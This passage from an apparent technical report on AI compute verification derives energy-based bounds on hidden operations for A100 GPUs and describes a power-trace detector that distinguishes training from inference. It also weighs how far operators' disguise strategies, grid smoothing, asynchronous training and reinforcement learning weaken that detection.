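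Finally, energy per operation rises with the square of the supply voltage, and chips raise their voltage to run at a higher clock speed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham could not control the clock speed on their machines. They estimate from the usual voltage range of about ±10% that this can change energy per operation by a factor of around 1.5.

*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate a fixed conversion rate between computation and energy is in ordinary use, on NVIDIA's B200 and only with matrix-heavy programs that run close to the chip's power limit. The predicted energy was off by 5.9% on average and by 25% at worst. The paper's own model, which accounts for voltage and every path that data take through the chip, reduced the average error to 0.69%. But that model needs counts of events inside the chip, and a verifier who had those counts would already have on-chip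 metering.

Power alone is even less informative when the B200 is at its power limit, because the chip slows its clock until it draws 1,000 W, whatever it is computing. Liu and colleagues wrote a multiplication program that used 5.6% less energy and ran 5.2% faster than the best version in NVIDIA's library, though both drew the same capped power.

### From power to a range of possible totals

Kimpson, Baker and Graham put these effects into one equation for the power of a chip:

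P = rF + P0

P is the power in watts and F is the number of operations per second. The energy that each additional operation costs is r, in joules. P0 is the overhead, meaning the power that the chip draws regardless of how much it computes, through leakage and idle circuits for example. The equation follows from the standard formula for the power of switching circuits, which also gives r:

r = α × (C/N) × V²

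Here C is the electrical capacitance of the chip's logic, α is the share of it that switches in one clock cycle, N is the number of operations the chip completes per cycle, and V is the voltage. Data values affect α, while the number format and memory use affect C/N. Clock speed affects r only through the voltage, because at a given voltage a faster clock raises power and the operation rate in proportion.

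The equation works well when the operator cooperates. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, made almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU and fitted a straight line to power against utilization for each type. The average error was around 10%, but it fell to about 1% when they fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of training examples the chip processes together). At a batch size of one, utilization fell below 1.3%, yet the chips drew about 60% as much power as at a batch size of 128.

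A verifier has to infer F from P without knowing r or P0. Many operations at a low r can use the same energy as fewer operations at a high r, so an energy reading is compatible with a range of totals.

### Deriving the bound

Over a window of T seconds, a chip can do at most C_max = F_max × T operations in the number format the operator declared, where F_max is its peak rate in that format. The operator declares C_dec operations, so the declared utilization is h = C_dec/C_max. The verifier wants to limit C_hid, the number of hidden operations. The bound, β, is the largest C_hid consistent with the energy reading, divided by C_max. A β of 0.5 would mean that the hidden work could equal half the chip's maximum for the window.

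We assume that the verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed by some other method that the declared work ran in the declared format.

The measured energy E is then the sum of declared work, hidden work and overhead:

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E0

The verifier does not see r_dec, the average cost of a declared operation, but tests on similar chips show that it lies between r_min and r_max. The overhead energy E0 also lies within a known range, whose width is ΔP0 watts multiplied by T. Hidden work can only add energy, so a reading is suspicious only if it is higher than honest work could explain. There is no alarm as long as:

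E ≤ r_max × C_dec + E0_max

Substituting the first expression for E and rearranging gives:

C_hid ≤ [(r_max − r_dec) × C_dec + (E0_max − E0)] ÷ r_hid

The right-hand side is largest when the declared work and the overhead use as little energy as possible and hidden operations are as cheap as the chip allows. Dividing by C_max then gives the energy limit:

energy limit = h × (r_max − r_min)/r_hid + ΔP0/(r_hid × F_max)

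This limit rises with h, because every declared operation adds some uncertainty about its cost.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the window, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the chip runs the hidden format γ times as fast as the declared one, then:

spare-capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Hidden work has to fit under both, so β(h) is the smaller of the energy limit and the spare-capacity limit.

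### The A100 measurements

Kimpson, Baker and Graham got r_min and r_max by multiplying matrices of a fixed size in 60 combinations of number format, memory location and data. Across all formats, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ. The bound assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared format, here 16-bit floating point, which narrows the range to 1.10–2.19 pJ.

The overhead, measured as the chip's power in five idle states, ranged from 62.9 W on a cold chip to 96.2 W just after heavy work. Allowing 5% for meter error at either end gives a band 41.2 W wide.

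A different experiment measured the energy used by hidden work. In each ten-second window, a fixed amount of declared work kept the chip busy 30% of the time. The experimenters then added increasing amounts of undeclared multiplication, and total energy rose almost perfectly linearly. The slope was 0.53 pJ per operation for 8-bit numbers, with a lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. This is below the 0.786 pJ minimum in the first experiment because an extra operation on a chip that is already on doesn't add the overhead energy again.

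The A100's published peak is 312 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit floating point and twice that in 8-bit integers, so γ = 2. The bound then takes only a few lines:

(r_max − r_min)/r_hid = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 = 2.14

ΔP0/(r_hid × F_max) = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 × 10^12 per second) = 41.2 ÷ 159 = 0.26

energy limit = 2.14h + 0.26

spare-capacity limit = 2(1 − h)

The two are equal at h = 1.74/4.14 = 0.42, where both come to 1.16.

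| Declared utilization h | Energy limit | Spare-capacity limit | β(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 2.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, then, the meter cannot exclude hidden work amounting to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run faster.)

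A real chip probably couldn't reach the bound, which sets every quantity to its worst value at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this with pairs of runs that used almost the same energy, one doing only the declared work and the other doing the same work plus undeclared work. The largest amount of undeclared work that passed the energy test, narrowly, was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, at a declared utilization of 21.6%, where the formula allows 0.72. The chip also fell well short of its published 8-bit speed, and using measured speeds instead of published ones lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91.

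Another reason to think that 0.41 overstates the danger is that the undeclared operations in that test used 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. The least energy-intensive useful 8-bit workload that the same researchers measured used about 2.5 pJ per operation. At that rate, the same energy would have been enough to use roughly 0.09 of the chip's capacity.

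Newer chips may raise the verifier's worst case. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists a peak rate for NVIDIA's B300 that is six times as high in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. With γ = 6 and the A100's energy figures unchanged, the worst case would rise to about 1.8. The B300's own energy figures will differ, so this estimate shows only the direction of the change.

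### What more knowledge buys

A verifier would rarely have only an energy reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how far β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row below includes the information and assumptions from the rows above it, and the last column applies the result to the example campus, which can perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations in thirty days.

| What the verifier adds | Worst-case β | Hidden operations on the campus in 30 days |
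|---|---|---|
| Confirmed number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Clock speed and memory use of the declared work | Not calculated | |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Assumption that hidden work costs as much as the tested AI workloads | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Assumption that the chip was never cold | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Re-execution helps because it shows the verifier how much energy the declared work uses with the real data. The range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ then shrinks to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. The figure of 0.34 assumes that this difference is 0.05 pJ, which is plausible for identical chips because three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, as it might be between different vendors' hardware, β would be about 0.54. A later section covers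 how a verifier would obtain a firm's in-house chips for this purpose.

All of this depends on the verifier knowing the clock speed. Otherwise, the operator could have run the declared work at a different voltage from the one used in the re-execution, and the factor of about 1.5 comes back. β then stays at around 1, so re-execution is barely better than checking the format. The chip could report its clock speed, the operator could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham, none of these methods is ready for use. In a self-operated fleet, the first two would also mean relying on the operator again.

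The drop to 0.071 comes from an assumption about what the operator would want to hide. The experimenters took one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text in two configurations. Each extra operation used at least 2.53 pJ, five times the earlier minimum, so the same spare energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations.

They don't claim that all useful work takes that much energy, and it very likely doesn't. Their 16-bit multiplications use at most 2.19 pJ, including the chip's overhead, and Karfakis and colleagues use a figure of just 0.70 pJ for a 16-bit matrix operation on the A100. A well-optimized training run could plausibly use less than 2.53 pJ per operation, so the 0.34 in the row above looks like the safer figure.

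A chip that works throughout the window cannot have the low overhead of a cold one, so the last step narrows the overhead band from 41.2 to 31.3 W and brings β to 0.059. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

Another option is to replace the assumption about AI workloads with the assumption that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, like most training of large models so far. This gives 0.66 without re-execution or 0.23 with it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham consider this assumption reasonable because 8-bit integers are a poor format for training a frontier model, but it is harder to defend on newer chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes training in an 8-bit floating-point format that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support directly, at twice the peak 16-bit rate.

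### What this means for the example campus

Undeclared work using 0.41 of capacity passed the energy test. On the campus, that share would be about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in thirty days, enough for a complete training run at the California and New York threshold. If every assumption holds, 0.059 of capacity could still be hidden, which is one and a half times the EU threshold over the same period.

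β is a share of capacity, so the margin also grows with time. Over a year, 0.059 of the campus's capacity is about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. A verifier who gets a satisfactory energy reading every month could still miss a run above 10^26 that the operator had spread over the whole year.

These numbers are only illustrative. Kimpson, Baker and Graham give no bound for more than one chip, because an operator with many chips can choose how to divide the declared work among them, and nobody has worked out how that affects β. They tested only A100s, not in-house chips such as TPUs. They also read energy from a counter on the chip, whereas an outside meter would include conversion losses and cooling, which widen the overhead band.

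The bound also excludes meter error, apart from the 5% allowance on the overhead. A 2% meter error could hide 2 MW of IT load on the campus, or 5.2 × 10^12 joules over thirty days. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough energy for 10^25 operations, which equals the EU threshold.

High declared utilization should lower the limit on hidden work because it leaves little spare capacity, but training runs don't reach the levels required. If the campus's declared work came to 80% of its peak, hidden work could not exceed 0.40 of capacity, or 1.0 × 10^26 operations. At 95%, the limit would be 2.6 × 10^25. The campus's actual 40% is typical, and it is almost exactly the utilization at which the formula allows the most hidden work. The formula treats the other 60% as free time, even though the chips may spend all of it waiting for data that the declared work needs. A verifier who could show that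 the declared work kept the chips busy during that time could set a much lower limit.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Baker and colleagues outline three methods of compute accounting that use sensors outside the chips to compare what the chips could have done with what the operator declared.

The simplest one hardly depends on energy. The verifier counts the hours during which chips were active, for instance with an electricity meter on each server's supply. It then works out how many hours the declared work would have needed if the operator had run it efficiently:

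hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

Suppose the campus declares a training run of 10^26 operations and the verifier assumes 50% utilization, which Baker and colleagues describe as commonly achieved in training. The declared run would account for 56 million of the 72 million accelerator-hours in thirty days. The other 16 million are enough for 3 × 10^25 operations at the same utilization and in the same format. This estimate is a tenth of what the worst-case energy bound allows, and it requires little more than knowing which chips were on.

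The weak point is the assumed utilization. If the verifier assumes 50% but an honest operator reaches only 40%, the operator will have used 69 million hours and be unable to explain 14 million of them. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator secretly reaches 50%, the same 14 million hours are available for hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier should assume the best utilization achievable in practice and help honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. That might work for a regulator and a single firm, but it would be awkward between rival states because the help would involve handing over technology.

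Another option, like the β bound, starts from energy. The verifier multiplies measured power by estimated operations per joule and sums the result over the window. Baker and colleagues accept that there is no simple way to infer a chip's rate of computation from such measurements. They expect the verifier might get only a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chips were training and another if they were doing inference. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of those options.

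That menu is essentially the range of possible totals that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate, so the two works agree that energy alone does not determine the number of operations. Both also rely on re-execution or something like it to check the declared work. (Mauricio Baker is an author of both, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.)

Baker and colleagues' approach and the β bound treat the operator's choices differently. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could model energy per operation with small error bars for any given workload, for example by assuming that the operator gets as much computation as it can out of the available power and cooling. The β bound allows for an operator that wastes or saves energy wherever that helps to hide work.

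Recent evidence supports the optimistic view for declared work. Karfakis and colleagues predicted the energy of training runs on two to eight A100s with an average error of 3.0%, using published energy figures for each component and no measurements of the workloads. Such a model needs a description of the work, which is missing for hidden work, so the energy per hidden operation, which has the largest effect on β, remains a guess.

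The energy-based option also has to separate the operations a model requires from those the hardware performs. Training often repeats some calculations because that is faster than storing the results. Baker and colleagues propose capping the ratio between the two counts, and expect inference to be easier because the counts should be equal by default. That seems too optimistic for inference with few simultaneous requests. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 generating text in small batches performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed, because the hardware pads its fixed-size blocks with zeros.

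The remaining option is to check whether the way a chip's power use varies over time fits the declared work. Kimpson (2026) has since tested a version of this with a sensor on a GPU's power supply, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

All of these methods can fail if the operator inflates its declaration. An operator that declares more computation than it performed can use the excess to explain hours or joules that went elsewhere, and the β bound assumes that this has not happened. Baker and colleagues want the verifier to look for duplicate declarations, require that intermediate results be reproducible as well as final ones, and search the declared code for calculations that serve no purpose. They expect the last of these to be the hardest.

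## Detecting training from the rhythm of a site's power draw

Second-to-second changes in a site's power draw, which an energy total leaves out, are evidence of what kind of work the chips are doing. A large training run makes thousands of accelerators raise and lower their power together, roughly once a second, while inference for many unrelated users does not. A verifier with a fast enough meter could therefore test a claim that a site runs only inference, without opening a server or relying on the operator's logs.

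### Why training has a rhythm

Training proceeds in iterations. In each one, every accelerator runs the model on its own portion of a batch of data (the forward pass), then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error (the backward pass). These proposed changes are called a gradient. Because each accelerator processes different data, their gradients differ, and they have to exchange and average them before the next iteration can start. Most of the arithmetic circuits are idle during the exchange.

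*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, includes power readings from a large training job on H100 servers. The chips can draw nearly their maximum power while computing and close to idle power while communicating. *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop at about 80% for an H100. Engineers overlap some communication with computation, but most training jobs still have a substantial synchronization step at the end of each iteration.

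If every chip dipped at a different moment, the dips would mostly cancel out, because the variation of N independent chips grows only with √N. The variation of N synchronized chips grows with N. For 100,000 accelerators, that is a difference of more than 300 times. Vercellino and colleagues saw the linear growth at a small scale. They trained an image model and fine-tuned a language model on up to 16 servers with four H100s each, and in both cases the standard deviation of power rose in proportion to the number of servers. (It covers whole sessions, including start-up and evaluation, so it doesn't isolate the once-a-second cycle.)

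Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, turned this cycle into a load model to study whether data centers could destabilize a power grid. In their model, iteration i lasts

T_i = 1 / [f0 × (1 + ξ_i)]

where f0 is the job's basic frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), and ξ_i is a random variation of around 10%. The high-power phase takes up 55–80% of the iteration, and power in the low phase is 30% lower on average. One training run accounts for 90% of the site's AI load, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. On the example campus, with its IT load of 100 MW, the main run would swing between about 90 and 63 MW every second or so.

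Some training runs have cycles much shorter or longer than about one second. In the trace that Choukse and colleagues published, most of the variation lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and they report that power dips can be as infrequent as once every tens of seconds, depending on job size. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes large steps every few seconds. The communication periods that Mughees and colleagues give are much shorter, corresponding to 20–40 Hz. This spread matters because any detector has to search a limited band of frequencies.

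Inference also has cycles, since a language model produces text one step at a time. But the serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. New requests arrive at random, and each one causes a short burst of power draw while the model processes the prompt. Servers that handle different users also don't need to wait for one another. The measured traces in Mughees and colleagues' review are consistent with this, showing repeated drops during training and irregular bursts during inference.

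### Following a frequency that wanders

The simplest way to find a rhythm is to compute the spectrum of a long recording, which shows how strongly the power draw varies at each frequency, and look for a sharp peak. During training, the peak can move because an iteration can't finish until the slowest chip does, so one overheating accelerator or congested link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Over a long recording, this spreads the peak across nearby frequencies and makes it stand out less.

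In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also derived the energy bound, adapted a technique from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers also need to find a faint tone whose pitch drifts. Their detector splits five minutes of readings from a single meter into 36 overlapping 16-second frames, each starting 8 seconds after the one before.

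The spectrum of a 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 Hz apart, so the search band from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency bins. For each bin k in frame j, the detector calculates a contrast:

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

Here S(k, j) is the strength of the variation in that bin, and M(j) is the median strength across the band in the same frame. A contrast of 0 means the bin is at the median, and a contrast of 2.8 means it is about 16 times as strong. Dividing by the median keeps a general rise in activity from looking like a rhythm.

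The detector then looks for the path through the frames, one bin per frame, that has the highest score:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames and k_j is the bin that the path occupies in frame j. A path's score is the total contrast of the bins it passes through, minus λ for every bin it moves between frames, with λ set to 1. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying all of the roughly 10^49 possible paths. It works forward one frame at a time, because the best path to a given bin depends only on the best paths to the bins in the previous frame.

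Take a small example with four frames and three of the bins:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9375 Hz | **2.8** | **2.5** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 0.6 | 0.9 | **2.7** | 0.8 |
| 0.8125 Hz | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **2.6** |

The training run slows down slightly in frames 3 and 4. The scores along the bold path add up to 2.8 + 2.5 + 2.7 + 2.6 = 10.6. Subtracting a penalty of 2 for its two moves gives V = (10.6 − 2) ÷ 4 = 2.15. A path that stayed at 0.9375 Hz would score only 5.8 ÷ 4 = 1.45, which is roughly why a fixed-frequency test does worse when the rhythm drifts.

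Without a rhythm, noise might put the strongest bin alternately at the top and bottom of the table, with a contrast of 1.5 each time. A path that followed it would collect 6.0 but lose 2 for each of the three jumps, leaving zero. A path that stayed in the top row would collect 1.5 twice, and if the other two contrasts were zero, V would be 0.75. In the full-size version, Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, and one example trace of inference scored 0.73.

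### Performance on simulated sites

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated power traces. For sites with a large training run, they used Ko and Zhu's model, with one run taking 90% of the load and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs sharing the rest, and added a slow drift to the main run's frequency. For compliant sites, they replaced the main run with inference and kept the small jobs. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of five-minute windows from compliant sites.

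The path-search detector caught every window with training when the frequency drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A conventional test for a fixed peak caught 98% without drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. An idealized test given the average spectra of both kinds of site in advance caught every window, at most four percentage points more than the detector.

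These results are strong, but they depend on the simulation. Each setting had only 200 traces of each kind, so a 1% false-alarm rate means two compliant traces were flagged, and the true rate could easily be two or three times as high. More seriously, nobody has tried the detector on a working multi-accelerator site. Ko and Zhu had no facility measurements either, because operators keep them private. They report that their profiles resemble public traces, including some on Google Cloud's blog, and that researchers at Amazon's cloud business and Meta found the profiles consistent with their own experience. They call the 90% share an educated estimate.

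The inference model has weaker support than the training model because Kimpson and colleagues had to devise it themselves and have not checked it against measurements. They tried to make detection difficult by simulating inference that fluctuates more strongly than training within the search band, and by treating the whole load as one serving system. In a load made up of many independent servers, the fluctuations would partly cancel.

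A verifier would also have to reset the threshold at a real site, using either recordings from when no training was running or artificial traces derived from the site's readings. When a firm runs its own fleet, the verifier may have only the operator's word that no training took place during a given period. To address this, the verifier could, for example, watch the operator run known inference jobs for a few days.

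### What the meter has to record

The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. When the meter averaged each reading over a full second, detection fell to 32%, even with 20 readings a second.

Averaging over a window of τ seconds multiplies a variation of frequency f by

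|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If a site's power draw rises and falls once per second (1 Hz), averaging each reading over half a second leaves 64% of the variation. Averaging over a full second removes all of it, because each reading then covers one complete cycle and the highs and lows cancel out.

The detector needs at least two power readings a second. At that rate, a meter can directly show only rhythms up to 1 Hz. Faster rhythms appear at a false, lower frequency, where the detector can still follow them. But many meters filter out fast variation to prevent this, and such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

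Utilities commonly read their meters every 15 minutes, which is far too slow to detect a 1 Hz swing. By the same formula, averaging over 900 seconds leaves at most 1/2,800 of such a swing, so the 27 MW swing on the example campus would shrink to less than 10 kW. A 15-minute reading could still show whether a site's load follows its users' daily activity, but that clue may be unreliable. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, used records of 98,000 batch jobs and 44 million inference requests to simulate sites where inference and queued batch jobs share the same chips. The queued jobs filled the capacity that users left idle, so a mixed site often had a steadier load than a site with only one kind of work.

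An operator's existing monitoring may also be too slow. At Meta's site, the logged rack readings are one-second averages, and the sensors further up the power path report at most once a second. A verifier would probably have to install its own meters there, though a meter clamped around a cable can take readings fast enough without changes to the servers.

### From five minutes to a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a compliant site would set off the detector about three times a day, and if the windows were independent, there would be a 94% chance of at least one false alarm each day. No regulator could investigate that many alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also discard weak evidence that might add up over many windows.

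Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the windows in a sequential test. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated compliant windows and calculate p, roughly the share of compliant windows that score at least as high. They convert p into a factor:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The test starts at 1 and multiplies by the factor from each new window. It raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

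| Score compared with compliant windows | p | Factor e |
|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| In the top 1% | 0.01 | 5 |
| Higher than all 5,000 | 0.0002 | 35 |

One false alarm at the 1% level multiplies the product by 5, and five ordinary windows bring it back to about where it started. Two windows in a row with scores above every compliant score raise it to about 1,250, so a plainly visible training run could trigger the alarm in ten minutes.

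For a compliant site, the factors average 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the product has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the test raised three alarms, which is consistent with that limit. The guarantee assumes that windows are independent, and a persistent quirk in a real site's equipment could break that assumption.

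The guarantee also applies to one continuous test. Most factors at a compliant site are below 1, so the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window and is tiny after a day. The test would then take a long time to detect a weak signal that began on the second day. A verifier could restart the test every day, but this would produce roughly one false alarm per site every three years.

### The cost of disguising a run

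Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight strategies that an operator might use to disguise a training run. Seven were largely ineffective. Even at its most successful, none of the seven hid more than about a quarter of the windows, and the setting that did so more than doubled the time needed to process the same data. The remaining strategy worked in its most extreme settings. It had two versions, each tested on 200 simulated day-long runs:

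| Outcome | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra training compute needed | 267% | 93% |

The version that hid more also took fewer resources, and 13% of its runs went undetected for the full day. For nearly all of those runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so longer monitoring would not have helped detect them.

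Both versions kept the chips busy but made the model learn less from each piece of data, so the operator needed more compute to reach the same result. On the example campus, 93% more compute would lengthen a run of 10^26 operations from 29 to 56 days. That delay might be too long for a firm racing its competitors, but a state with a secret program and plenty of chips might accept it.

The penalty figures come from a language model with 30 million parameters, trained on a single A100. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and their penalty might be smaller or larger. When the researchers tuned the training settings separately for normal and disguised training, the penalty for the second version fell from 93% to 81%. A determined operator could spend longer looking for better settings, so 93% is better read as a first estimate than as a minimum.

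### Other loads with the same rhythm

The detector finds a periodic load, which work other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with three more elaborate classifiers, which used up to eight features of the trace or the shape of its waveform. All three separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then gave the classifiers five simulated loads that don't train a model, including a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that switches back and forth. Every classifier flagged each load as training in at least 97% of traces.

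If two kinds of work produce the same power trace, no algorithm that uses only the trace can distinguish them. The practical danger is that a developer is falsely accused of training a model. For example, bulk testing of a finished model can repeat the same steps on many chips at once, so it may look like training, even though a safety regulator would want the developer to do it.

Hardware can also produce a rhythm. On single A100s, the researchers measured a variation in power draw between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. This variation should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different cards are not synchronized. Gravitational-wave observatories keep catalogs of the frequencies at which their equipment produces false signals, and a verifier could keep a similar catalog for each data center. But compiling it would require access to the hardware,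 and the verifier could more easily miss real training at a listed frequency.

An alarm is therefore a reason to question the operator, who could answer by showing which job was running at the time. The verifier could then check that answer by re-running the job.

### Several jobs behind one meter

A single job dominates each simulated site. In a separate test, the classifiers still caught every training run when it made up only half of the load behind the meter and the rest was unrelated work. Kimpson and colleagues also reduced the main run to as little as 20% of the load and still detected every case, but they filled the freed capacity with other training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms of their own. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would find one small run at a site otherwise full of inference.

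Very small runs may be hard to detect. The simulated compliant sites include four small training jobs, each using 1.25% of the load, and the alarm threshold is set so that these rarely trigger it. On the example campus, 1.25% is 1,250 accelerators. A run at the EU threshold spread over a year needs about 800, so a detector set up this way at the site's main supply would probably miss it. If the run were concentrated behind one of Meta's switchboards, which each supply about 1,400 GPUs, it would be the largest load there.

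Several large runs can also interfere with one another. When Ko and Zhu reduced the main run's share from 90% to 60% and added smaller jobs, the variation around 1 Hz weakened while components near 0.5 and 1.8 Hz grew. The 1.8 Hz component is outside the detector's band. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their power cycles partly offset one another. The purpose is to protect the grid, but the delays would also weaken the signal at the main meter.

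Perhaps the most basic limit is that training is allowed at many sites. The detector can provide evidence against an operator's claim to run only inference. But if the operator has declared a training run, the verifier should expect a rhythm in the site's power draw, and could detect an undeclared run beside it only by picking out a second rhythm. The verifier would then have to match each rhythm to a job and estimate the job's size, on which energy totals place only weak limits. Google uses its TPUs for both training and inference, so a simple yes-or-no test would be useful only at sites, or parts of sites, that it reserved for inference.

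### Smoothing to protect the grid

Operators already have a strong reason to remove the rhythm the detector relies on. Power swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts can make generators and long transmission lines vibrate at their natural frequencies, which can damage turbine shafts. Choukse and colleagues describe utility requirements that limit how fast a site's load may change and how much it may vary at critical frequencies. Their example range, 0.1 to 20 Hz, includes the detector's whole search band. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites recommendations that would make similar limits a condition of connecting to the grid.

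There are three main kinds of smoothing. Software can give the chips extra calculations during the communication phase so their power draw doesn't fall. The chip's firmware can enforce a minimum power level and limit how fast power changes. Batteries or capacitors can supply power when demand is high and recharge when it is low.

All three smoothing methods are coming into use. Meta tested software smoothing on its large GB200 training cluster, and Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses completely and reduced performance by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that the company has also adopted a software method. NVIDIA offers power floors and adjustable ramp rates on its GB200 hardware, and its *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes energy storage inside the next generation of racks.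 Oracle objects that the smoothing built into some newer racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use.

Meta's results undercut the claim that hiding a training run adds a lot of overhead. Disguising the schedule took at least 81% more compute in the small-scale tests, but smoothing the power draw, which grid rules may require anyway, added less than 3% overhead for Meta. An operator that smoothed its power draw would not look suspicious, since it could cite its utility's rules.

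It is uncertain how much of the rhythm survives smoothing, but the detector can work with a weak one. If smoothing removed 90% of the example campus's 27 MW swing, the remaining 2.7 MW would still be 2.7% of the IT load, while the meter noise in the simulations was only about 0.5% of the average reading. Kimpson and colleagues also found that partly filling in the low-power phase did not defeat the detector in simulation. Meta's result comes from a plot of the cluster's power, in which a faint rhythm could be hard to see.

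*Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites simulations in which a large battery system removed only part of the fluctuations in power draw. Rack-level designs may do better. *EasyRider* describes a power supply that spreads millisecond changes over thirty seconds or more, which should leave very little fluctuation at 1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load entirely, but they accept that such storage would erase the signal at a grid-side meter.

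If a battery smooths the site's power draw, a verifier can place the meter between the battery and the accelerators. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the rack, the meter has to be there too. Software smoothing is harder to counter because it runs extra calculations to flatten the chip's own power draw, so no upstream power meter can recover the training rhythm. A sensor would have to distinguish the extra calculations from the real ones.

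### Training without a shared rhythm

The detector relies on all the chips in a run waiting for one another. In asynchronous training, chips continue without waiting and incorporate the others' updates later. To represent this, Kimpson and colleagues simulated one run whose rhythm drifted and slipped, and their three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of its traces. They did not test a run with no common cycle at all. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous methods can make models less accurate and slow their progress, so developers have a reason to avoid them for large runs. That may change, particularly if developers spread runs over distant sites, where waiting slows training more.

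Reinforcement learning is a more immediate problem because developers already use it widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and post-training, which refines the result. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts tasks such as math or coding problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, and only the adjustment requires the chips to exchange gradients.

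A power meter could therefore record long periods that look like inference in the middle of a training run. If the same chips alternate between generating attempts and adjusting the model, their power draw may still cycle, but the period could be minutes instead of a second. The detector could search lower frequencies, but it would need longer frames and more time to reach a decision.

How much this matters depends on reinforcement learning's share of training compute, and the evidence on that is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as highly compute-intensive and post-training as moderately so. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measured how best to divide a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%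 as the budget grew. For the larger models tested, more reinforcement learning brought little benefit on one measure of success and sometimes slightly worsened results, so the share need not keep rising.

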